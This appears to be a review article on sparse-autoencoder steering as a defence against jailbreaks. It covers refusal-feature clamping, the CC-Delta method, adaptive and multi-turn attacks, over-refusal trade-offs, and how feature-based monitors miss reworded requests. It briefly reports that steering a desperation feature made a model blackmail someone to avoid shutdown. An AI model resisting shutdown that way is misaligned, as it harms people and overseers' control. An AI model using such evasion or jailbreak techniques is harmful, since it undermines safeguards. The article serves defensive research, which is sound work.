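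The main tests used strengths of 10 and 12. Besides Wild Guard, they included XSTest, which mixes blunt unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Crescendo tested multi-turn jailbreaks. In it, another language model starts an innocent conversation and works towards a harmful goal over up to ten turns, backing up when refused. Three benchmarks measured general ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table also gives results for the unsteered model with a system prompt that told it to behave responsibly and resist repeated attempts. All figures are percentages.

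| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
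| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The gain on Wild Guard is large. The Crescendo result is harder to interpret, because the system prompt did slightly better than the strongest steering and barely lowered benchmark scores. The Crescendo scores also look unreliable. In a separate set of runs with what appears to be the same system prompt, 71.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.4% in the original runs. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this discrepancy partly to the difficulty of using a language model as judge.

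Over-refusal soon exceeded the gain in safety. On Wild Guard, steering at strength 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. At strength 12, the increases were 38 points for unsafe prompts and 62 for safe ones. Joad and colleagues later found that refusal and over-refusal also share a common control in other models.

The benchmark losses were more surprising. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal can't explain the losses. At strength 12, the model's accuracy on school-level world history fell from 81% to 27%, about the rate expected from guessing among four options, and its accuracy on marketing fell from 89% to 41%. It also chose option C far too often.

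Lower clamping strengths preserved more of the model's general ability, but they look much weaker against an attacker who can respond to them. With features 22373 and 20528 both clamped at between 4 and 6, MMLU accuracy fell by about 7 points at most, and the success rate of an automated attack that appends an optimised string to a request fell from 54% to between 13% and 3%. But O'Brien and colleagues had generated the strings against the unsteered model, so this was not an adaptive test. They also tried an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting its request in response to the target's replies. With feature 22373 at strengths of 4 and 6, that attack still succeeded 87% and 82% of the time. Its success rate fell to 10% only at strength 12, where the model's general abilities had collapsed. The two tests used different features and different judges, so the figures aren't strictly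 comparable.

The setting with low measured loss may also do more damage than the three benchmarks show. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested other steering vectors in four models and found that steering could stay within a fixed loss on chosen benchmarks and still damage abilities that those benchmarks did not cover.

### Why harmless questions suffer

The SAE itself does little damage. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering, MMLU accuracy fell by 2 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 3. They also amplified feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and this sometimes reduced performance more than amplifying the refusal feature did. With feature 216 amplified, the model responded to a request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles by saying that the philosopher Alan Turing had created them.

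Part of the explanation is that many of the dictionary's directions must overlap, because it has eight times as many features as an activation has numbers. Suppose that a later part of the model detects sums, and that each unit of d lowers its score by 0.1. Adding 12d then lowers the score by 1.2 on every token. If a sum normally scores 1, the model no longer detects it, so the change unintentionally impairs arithmetic.

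Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this idea on 300 features in each of four small or mid-sized models. Duan added each feature's direction to the last token and counted how many later features changed. Statistics available before steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is and which features tend to fire with it, partly predicted this count. But the best predictor differed between models, and the predictions were weaker in Gemma-2-2B, so overlap between directions probably doesn't fully explain the side effects. Strong steering may also move activations outside the range the model learned to operate in. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its explanation of lost capability on this assumption.

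If most of the damage comes from steering text that doesn't need it, steering less often should prevent most of that damage. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by steering at strength 12 only when a separate classifier judged a prompt unsafe. The model then refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and only 9.1% of safe ones. MMLU accuracy recovered to 66.2% and GSM8K to 84.7%. The test conditions favoured this method, since the classifier came from the makers of Wild Guard and also judged whether the replies were refusals.

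Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, found much the same with a gate based on SAE features of the prompt. Their defence, tested on Qwen3.5-4B, suppresses features that support a harmful reply and strengthens refusal features. When they applied it to every prompt, it changed 26.4% of the outputs it should have left alone, compared with 0.1% with the gate. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 45.4% without the gate and 49.9% with it, against 50.0% for the unsteered model.

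An operator can also steer for less time. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used difference-in-means directions to steer only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and preserved more of the model's general ability. In one example, steering made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Steering past that point adds little to the refusal but keeps disturbing the rest of the model's behaviour. Short steering wouldn't fix over-refusal by itself, because it would still apply to harmless requests. Apple's researchers later tried to reduce the side effects of steering in a defence called CC-Delta.

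Another experiment also suggests that feature 22373 represents more than refusal. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's raw score instead of clamping it, which changes nothing when the score is zero. Multiplying by 100 hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, so the feature must have had a nonzero score on ordinary quiz questions. This is weak evidence about what the feature means, because a factor that large could have amplified faint scores that the SAE would normally discard. It does show that amplifying only existing scores fails to confine the steering to dangerous requests.

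### Whether a better feature would help

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that poor results with SAE steering come largely from choosing the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. To identify output features, they strengthen each feature after a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and check whether the words its direction promotes become more likely. In two Gemma-2 models, few features scored highly as both. Features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features, and those in the last third were mostly output features.

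Discarding features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a method makes a model write about a given concept. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over scores published earlier by the benchmark's makers. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score by less, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, while prompting alone scored about 1.07.

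This criticism applies to part of the Phi-3 experiment. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 for its training loss, and it is early in the model, where Arad and colleagues would expect to find detectors. But O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 by testing its effect on refusals, which is a kind of output test. They did not select for low side effects, though doing so might have mattered. With the runner-up, feature 20528, at strength 12, the model refused 79% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 19% of safe ones, a much better trade-off than with feature 22373. MMLU accuracy still fell to 57.5%, slightly below its level with feature 22373 at strength 10, so in this comparison the better feature greatly reduced over-refusal but did not protect general knowledge.

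Labels are little help in choosing which feature to steer. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two features that both seem to represent the colour green. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer to red. The first feature's connections to later features mostly concerned the numerical colour codes used in programming. Suppressing this feature changed the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

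Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature, Claude averaged 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and its strongest downstream connections improved the average to 0.355. The added information therefore helps predict what a feature does, but not enough to pick the right one reliably, and ten groups is a small test. The note also doesn't measure damage to unrelated abilities, so it can't show that a misleading label caused Phi-3 Mini's losses.

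### A sensitive control

Anyone who can adjust a feature that controls refusal can change whether the model refuses. Researchers have also studied weakening refusal in Phi-3 Mini as a way to jailbreak it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that misuse of steering adds no new threat, since it requires the model's weights. Steering other features can also undermine safe behavior, and not only in small open models. Goel and colleagues got Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down by strengthening one feature related to desperation, in a test scenario where the model normally refuses.

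Well-intentioned operators can also damage a model. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature that, at strength 2.5, raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. At strength 3, refusals rose by only 2 more percentage points, while GSM8K accuracy fell to 7%.

A user who can only send text cannot turn down a feature that an operator clamps on every token. This is an advantage over a refusal that depends on the model detecting harm. The user can still look for wording that leads the rest of the model to comply, and about a third of the Crescendo conversations succeeded at strength 12. Steering only risky prompts avoids most of the side effects but loses this advantage, because the defence then depends on the classifier.

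## Apple's jailbreak defence built on sparse features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues at Apple measured how jailbreak text changes a model's features on a harmful request, then steered the model to reverse that change. Their method, context-conditioned delta steering (CC-Delta), differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft, who picked their feature by looking at what fired during a single refusal. At moderate strength, CC-Delta reduced general knowledge very little in four open models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues saw large benchmark losses in Phi-3 Mini. However, the four models got worse at following instructions.

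### Comparing the same words in two settings

Some jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and wrap other text around it. Because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, text placed before the request can change the model's activations on the request's words. CC-Delta measures this change by comparing the activations on those words with and without the jailbreak text. Since both prompts contain the same request, its subject mostly cancels out, unlike in comparisons between harmful and harmless requests.

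For each pair of prompts, the method finds the tokens of the plain request inside the longer prompt. It runs both prompts through the model and through an SAE at one middle layer, then averages each feature's strength over the matched tokens. The shift for one feature in one pair is

shift = average strength in the plain request − average strength on the same words inside the jailbreak

A positive shift means the jailbreak weakened the feature. The list d contains each feature's average shift over all the pairs.

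The dictionaries have between 65,000 and 131,000 features, so many features will shift by chance. CC-Delta first discards features that turn up in too many of the pairs to be informative. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of the shift and checks whether the large shifts mostly go the same way. A correction for the number of features tested aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features that pass. The method ranks the survivors by

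score = |median shift| / (standard deviation of the shifts + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature scores highly if it shifts by a similar amount in almost every pair. The operator keeps the top n features.

The procedure needs only prompts, so nobody has to make the model write harmful replies. The selection does not use the feature labels.

### Why the defence reduces to one vector

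When the model runs, CC-Delta encodes the activation h as feature strengths z and adds a(m * d) to them. Here a is the steering strength, m has a 1 for each chosen feature and a 0 for every other, and * multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The method then decodes the result and restores the reconstruction error:

h′ = W_dec(z + a(m * d)) + b_dec + [h − (W_dec z + b_dec)]

The terms W_dec z and b_dec cancel, which leaves

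h′ = h + a W_dec(m * d)

The added term is the same for every token of every prompt, so an operator can compute it once and run the model without the SAE. Assogba and colleagues compared steering with and without the SAE on about 16,000 token positions per model and found differences no larger than rounding error. The steering step took 13 to 29 times as long with the SAE.

Unlike CC-Delta, clamping needs the SAE to run during generation, because the size of the change depends on the feature's current strength. CC-Delta has the same form as dense steering, which adds a difference in means computed directly from the activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the standard version of dense steering, which uses hundreds of contrasting pairs to reduce noise in the vector.

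The SAE therefore contributes only the choice of vector. If m kept every feature, W_dec d would be the average difference between the SAE's reconstructions of the plain and wrapped requests. That is the ordinary difference in means over those tokens, minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the gain must come from leaving features out.

The toy dictionary from earlier shows how. Suppose four pairs of prompts produce these shifts, and the dictionary's other two features do not shift at all:

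| Feature | Shifts in the four pairs | Average | Median | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computer security | 12, 0, −1, 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 2. Intent to harm | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3. Request for instructions | −1, −1, −2, −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Feature 1 has the largest average shift, but nearly all of it comes from one request. Four pairs are too few for the real test, but the scores illustrate the idea. Keeping features 2 and 3 gives W_dec(m * d) = (0, 2.5, −1.5). With a = 0.4, the method adds (0, 1, −0.6), so the activation (3, 0.2, 2) becomes (3, 1.2, 1.4).

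Steering through the SAE gives the same answer. The SAE encodes the activation as strengths of 3, 0 and 2, steering changes them to 3, 1 and 1.4, and adding back the reconstruction error of (0, 0.2, 0) gives (3, 1.2, 1.4). Without the selection step, the added vector would have been (1.2, 1, −0.6), and it would have moved every prompt, including one about a recipe, towards computer security.

### Four models and twelve kinds of jailbreak

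Assogba and colleagues tested the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because public SAEs exist for all four. They used 808 harmful requests and twelve fixed types of jailbreak, six that wrap text around the request and six that rewrite it. They derived CC-Delta's vector from five of the wrapping types, so the sixth and all the rewriting types could test it on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They tested an adaptive attack separately.

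The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness score that two automated graders gave the replies. The utility score averages three measures: MMLU for knowledge, IFEval for following explicit instructions, and a language model's rating of the replies' fluency. To compare methods with adjustable strength, Assogba and colleagues set a limit on how far any one utility measure could fall, then took each method's safest setting within that limit.

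They compared CC-Delta with dense steering and with two methods that retrain the model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on harmful text until its activations there are at right angles to their original directions. A second loss term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. If a jailbreak gets past refusal, the model should be unable to continue the harmful reply, and may produce nonsense.

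The other method is latent adversarial training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted form of it in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The method first searches for a bounded change to the activations that would push the model towards a harmful reply, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the harmless reply despite that change. Repeating these steps prepares the model for internal disturbances, whatever wording might cause them.

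Assogba and colleagues retrained both on more data than CC-Delta received, so they treat the comparison as a rough guide. They also included a reminder in the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Each cell below gives safety and then utility on the fixed jailbreaks. For the two steering methods, no utility measure fell by more than 10 points.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
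|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Dense steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

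CC-Delta was safer than dense steering on all four models. The gap was 13 points on Qwen but less than half a point on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, dense steering had no useful setting within the limit, because its effects appear abruptly as the strength increases. CC-Delta has two controls, the number of features and the strength, so an operator can adjust the balance between safety and utility in smaller steps.

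The sparse-feature defence did better than dense steering on all four models against unfamiliar jailbreaks, but dense steering did better on Gemma-2-9B against familiar ones. Features chosen from wrapped requests also helped against rewritten ones. This is encouraging because the selection method needs matching words to compare, so it can't use jailbreaks that rewrite the request completely.

CC-Delta compares less well with the other defences. On Llama, a reminder in the prompt achieved higher safety than CC-Delta with no loss of utility. On the other three models, the reminder was 3 to 7 points less safe than CC-Delta but preserved almost all utility. At this setting, latent adversarial training was safer than CC-Delta on Qwen and lost less utility. On the two Gemma models it was far safer but lost more utility, and stronger CC-Delta settings could not match its safety without losing even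 more. On Llama, however, Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta can approach latent adversarial training's safety with much better utility.

### What the defence costs

CC-Delta mainly weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. At the settings in the table, IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. Across settings, the more safety improved, the more IFEval scores tended to fall. Assogba and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction-following and jailbreak resistance are closely linked in these models. That seems plausible, since many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions that conflict with its training, and a model that follows instructions less readily will also follow those less readily.

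Over-refusal was a smaller problem than in Phi-3 Mini. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, compliance fell more slowly than IFEval scores or fluency as safety rose.

The utility scores include fluency, which Assogba and colleagues rated on replies to harmful requests. Circuit breakers scored below 4 out of 100 on fluency in three of the four models, which sharply lowered their utility scores. But Zou and colleagues designed the method to redirect harmful states towards "incoherent or refusal representations", so garbled replies to harmful requests are partly intended. On Qwen, circuit breakers lowered IFEval by only 3 points and MMLU by 1, so an operator who doesn't mind nonsense in reply to a dangerous request might well prefer them to CC-Delta on that model. They did damage the Gemma models, however, lowering IFEval by 46 points on the 9B version.

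Garbled text can also inflate the safety score. With no limit on utility loss, CC-Delta reached about 99% safety on every model, but fluency fell to 20 or less out of 100, and to zero on two of them. Those models had largely stopped writing readable replies to harmful requests, so the 99% score is weak evidence that they could have refused properly.

Both retraining methods reduced benchmark performance much less in their developers' tests than in Apple's. Zou and colleagues report losses of under 1% on standard benchmarks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3% and hardly changed its compliance with harmless requests. In Apple's runs, the same method cut Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 84.5 to 17.4. The models, training settings and tests all differ, and a method rarely does as well when rivals run it as when its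 developers do, so Apple's figures for these baselines probably understate what careful tuning could achieve.

### Why the selection matters

Assogba and colleagues removed parts of the selection procedure on Llama to see which ones mattered. When they averaged over all the tokens in each prompt, instead of only the matching words, utility fell much faster as safety rose. When they kept the matching words but ranked features by average shift, with no statistical filter, the trade-off also worsened substantially. Removing both steps destroyed fluency and MMLU scores.

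The most informative test applied the word-matching step to dense steering, and the resulting vector did not improve safety at any strength. Assogba and colleagues suspect that a dense vector needs information from the surrounding jailbreak text, which this step discards. In the SAE version, a small set of matching words was enough to identify useful features. So neither word matching nor the SAE alone explains the improvement. These tests used only the model on which CC-Delta had its largest lead over dense steering, so the steps may matter less on other models.

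Effective steering usually took tens to hundreds of features. This may partly explain why earlier SAE steering, which often used only one or a few features, gave disappointing results. Many small pushes along different directions can change refusal as much as one large push, with less effect on the model's other behaviour. The choice of features also matters. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAEs steer much better on the AxBench benchmark when labelled datasets, rather than descriptions written by a language model, are used to determine what each feature represents, though they still did not fully match prompting.

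Assogba and colleagues tried 13 Gemma SAEs that differed on two standard measures of quality, how many features they activate and how accurately they reconstruct the activation. Neither measure consistently predicted the balance between safety and utility.

All of the top 25 features chosen in Llama were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and only six fired there at all. This suggests that these jailbreaks suppress features of the original request more than they add new ones, which fits the finding by Yeo and colleagues that successful jailbreaks weaken harm features. The chosen features are hard to interpret. The top feature's label concerns legal limits on speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others concern musicians, health-conscious drinks and a web programming framework, and several have no known activating text.

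Some of the 25 features may respond to a word's position in the prompt rather than to harm, since wrapping a request moves its words later. Many of the features have almost the same average strength on the plain requests, about 10.8, despite their unrelated labels. Wrapping the same requests in harmless text would help to separate the two explanations. If the features do respond to position, the claim that CC-Delta reverses what a jailbreak does would be weaker, but the steering result would not be affected.

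### An attacker who adapts

The adaptive test is harder than the fixed jailbreaks. A second language model keeps revising the request, as in one of the Phi-3 tests, and here it has a limited number of attempts. The table gives the safety scores for two limits on utility loss.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, up to 10 points | Dense, up to 10 points | CC-Delta, up to 25 points | Dense, up to 25 points |
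|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering in every comparison, and by a wide margin on Llama and Qwen under the looser limit on utility loss. But under the stricter limit, which is closer to what would be acceptable in a commercial product, its safety score stayed below 40 on every model. It reached 77 to 93 only with losses of up to 50 points on a utility measure.

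Screening prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, a separate text classifier, improved safety more than CC-Delta did at settings where CC-Delta reduced utility only slightly. The classifier raised safety to between 36 and 39 in the adaptive test and to between 79 and 84 on the fixed jailbreaks. CC-Delta exceeds those figures only at stronger settings. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, since the utility scores do not count harmless prompts that it would block. The two methods can be combined, and Assogba and colleagues recommend steering as one layer among several.

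The adaptive attack works only through text and uses no knowledge of the defence. Nobody in the study attacked the models knowing which features CC-Delta had selected, or used the model's internal calculations to optimise an input against the steering vector. This is a serious gap because the defence uses public dictionaries and a published procedure, so someone with the same open model could compute a similar vector. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

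Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did test a different SAE defence against attackers with full access, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. They left the SAE in the running model and replaced the activation with its reconstruction, without restoring the error, so everything the later layers receive passes through a small number of features. Across six models, the median success rate was 19% for attacks optimised directly against the defended model, compared with 55% for attacks optimised against the undefended one. On ready-made jailbreak prompts, mean success fell from 23% to 16% according to one classifier, but only from 45% to 41% according to another. CC-Delta can't be assumed to have this protection, because it restores the error and so leaves the full activation available to later layers.

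Pairs of plain and wrapped requests can also serve as training data. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to respond to both versions the same way, using about 100 harmful pairs per model. This training blocked nearly all attacks, including adaptive ones, on most of the five reasoning models tested. It requires changing the model's weights, which is harder for an operator than switching a vector on or off.

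This ease could also help people who want to misuse the technique. Assogba and colleagues call it dual-use because the same search and steering could bring out undesirable behaviour.

Like the clamped feature in Phi-3 Mini, CC-Delta's vector is always active, regardless of what a user types, so fragile feature readings can't affect it. It is also applied with the same strength to every token, whether or not the request is harmful. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies the same limitation in dense steering, which doesn't account for how strongly the model already shows the target behaviour.

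One remedy comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a project by researchers at Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona. They use a linear probe to calculate a value g between 0 and 1 for each token, and scale the steering by it. For a fixed vector v, the result is

h′ = h + g(h)v

so tokens that look harmless stay almost unchanged. In their experiments on toxic text, this gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's abilities. Adding such a gate to CC-Delta might recover much of the lost instruction-following, but the defence would then be only as reliable as the probe.

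## A test of whether feature readings survive small changes of wording

A defence that steers only when a detector finds harm needs a reading that changes little when a user rephrases a request. Li and colleagues tested how stable SAE readings are in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features, although the strongest features stayed active.

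### Measuring how far a reading moves

Ideally, the closer two texts are in meaning, the more similar the features they activate would be. With an SAE, however, a request and its paraphrase may share few features, or a dangerous request may share most of its features with a harmless one.

Nobody can measure the distance between two meanings directly, so Li and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They assume that the two distances grow together:

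L₁ × edit distance ≤ distance in meaning ≤ L₂ × edit distance

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. If so, two texts that differ by one token should activate much the same features. An SAE is robust, on their definition, to the extent that this holds even for the most disruptive change of token.

The test assumes that small changes in wording make small changes in meaning, which is only roughly true. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with one edit, and a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A large change in the features is a fault only if the edit preserved the meaning, so tests with synonyms are easier to interpret than tests with arbitrary words.

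To compare two readings, Li and colleagues list the k strongest features for each text and compute the concept overlap ratio:

overlap = number of features on both lists / k

Here is an example with k = 6 and invented labels:

| Rank | "The company cut jobs" | "The firm cut jobs" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job losses | Job losses |
| 2 | Business news | Business news |
| 3 | Cost-cutting | Past events |
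| 4 | Past events | Cost-cutting |
| 5 | Company names | Law firms |
| 6 | Management | Partnerships |

Four features appear on both lists, so the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. The ratio ignores order within the list, so the swap in third and fourth place does not lower it, but a feature that slips from sixth place to seventh counts as lost. Some of the change between the lists may also be accurate, since "firm" suggests lawyers more than "company" does.

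### One synonym

The study used harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts, mostly between 5 and 30 tokens long. Li and colleagues added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end, where they should reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. They set k to the number of features active on an unrelated comparison text, so the ratio covers roughly all active features. The unrelated pairs they selected overlapped by less than 30%, or less than 35% for the smaller Gemma model.

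For the synonym test, a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Li and colleagues averaged their overlap with the original. They also picked five features per text and checked whether the synonym switched any of them on or off.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Overlap after one synonym | Selected features switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% | 0% |
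| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% | 0% |

The apparent conflict between the last two columns comes mostly from how Li and colleagues chose the individual features. To test whether a synonym could switch features off, they took the five strongest on the text. To test whether it could switch features on, they took the five weakest, some of which probably never fire on anything. These are the features least likely to change. The zeros are encouraging for a monitor that relies on very strong features, but the individual tests didn't cover features of medium strength, where most of the turnover evidently happens.

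*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) found similar turnover when it compared the features on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. One would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the features for "shovel" and add a few for "yellow", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The pattern was broadly the same in models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. An adjective changes the meaning more than a synonym does, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

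### What a linear probe could still detect

When Li and colleagues chose the changed token to disturb the reading, the overlap fell much further, and they could switch many individual features on or off.

This could mean that the model itself had come to represent the text differently, in which case the SAE would only be reporting the change. To check, they trained a linear probe on the raw activations for each of the four subjects. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 manipulated inputs and measured how many more cases it missed, in percentage points:

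| What the probe detects | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Arts and humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 4.5 points, and the increase for harmful requests was 2.3 points. The model's representation of these subjects barely changed, but the SAE's description of the same activations changed a great deal. The worst result was for sentiment. Changing one word can change much of a sentence's meaning there, so a few of those misses may be correct readings of the changed sentence.

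This is the most important result in the study because it locates the weakness in the SAE rather than the model, but it has two limits. First, a probe measures only one direction among thousands. The activation could have moved far in other directions, and some of the new features may describe that movement accurately. Second, the overlap can fall sharply while the few features that matter for detecting harm stay on. A closer comparison would run a harm detector built from SAE features on the same inputs and count its misses.

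The result is also limited because Li and colleagues chose the inputs to disturb the SAE, not the probe. It shows that the information survived an attack on the SAE, which is weaker than showing that a probe resists an attack aimed at it. Later tests of probes in commercial use are relevant to whether probes can resist such attacks.

### Scores close to the cutoff

The simplest explanation for the turnover is the threshold effect from the toy dictionary. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.00 and a raw score of 1.02, so it is active at strength 1.02. A synonym lowers the score to 0.98, and the strength drops to zero. A strong feature falls from 6.00 to 5.20 and stays active. Its score changed 20 times as much, but the overlap ratio counts only the first feature as lost. A linear probe has no such internal threshold, so if it gave the borderline score a weight of 1, its total would change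 by 0.04.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how a feature's distance from the activation cutoff affects whether it survives paraphrasing in TopK SAEs. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that, if it is active on a text, it remains active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, active features with scores closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. One feature ranked last of the 128 active features, with a score 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the content, it fell to 155th and was no longer active.

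Common features survived paraphrasing much more often than rare ones. In the largest dictionary, features active on at least half of the activations survived 96% of the time, compared with 58% for features active on between 0.5% and 5%. This is a concern for safety uses, because features for particular dangers will usually be rare. But the problem varies a lot between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features survived at least 93% of the time.

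Bolik and colleagues also found signs of a threshold effect. About 80% of the features that the noun had lost but that had been active in earlier layers had scores near zero on the noun. Few had strongly negative scores, which would have suggested that the adjective suppressed them.

### Features that stand in for each other

A broad feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to the penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

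Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, p and q, each of length 1. The activation on the word "short" is then p + q. An SAE with one feature for each concept needs both features at strength 1, a total of 2. If the second feature instead has the combined direction (p + q)/√2, it can reproduce the activation alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths, so training favours the second arrangement. The "starts with S" feature then becomes inactive on "short", although it still fires on other words that start with S.

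Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to that word, fired instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. A linear probe still classified the word correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not eliminate it.

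A developer could easily miss the gaps because they look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of the words it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. It also describes partial absorption, in which the broad feature still fires, but weakly. A broad feature for fraud could have the same kind of gap for one type of fraud. The model would still represent a request of that type as fraudulent, and a narrower feature would carry that information, but a monitor that reads only the broad feature would miss it.

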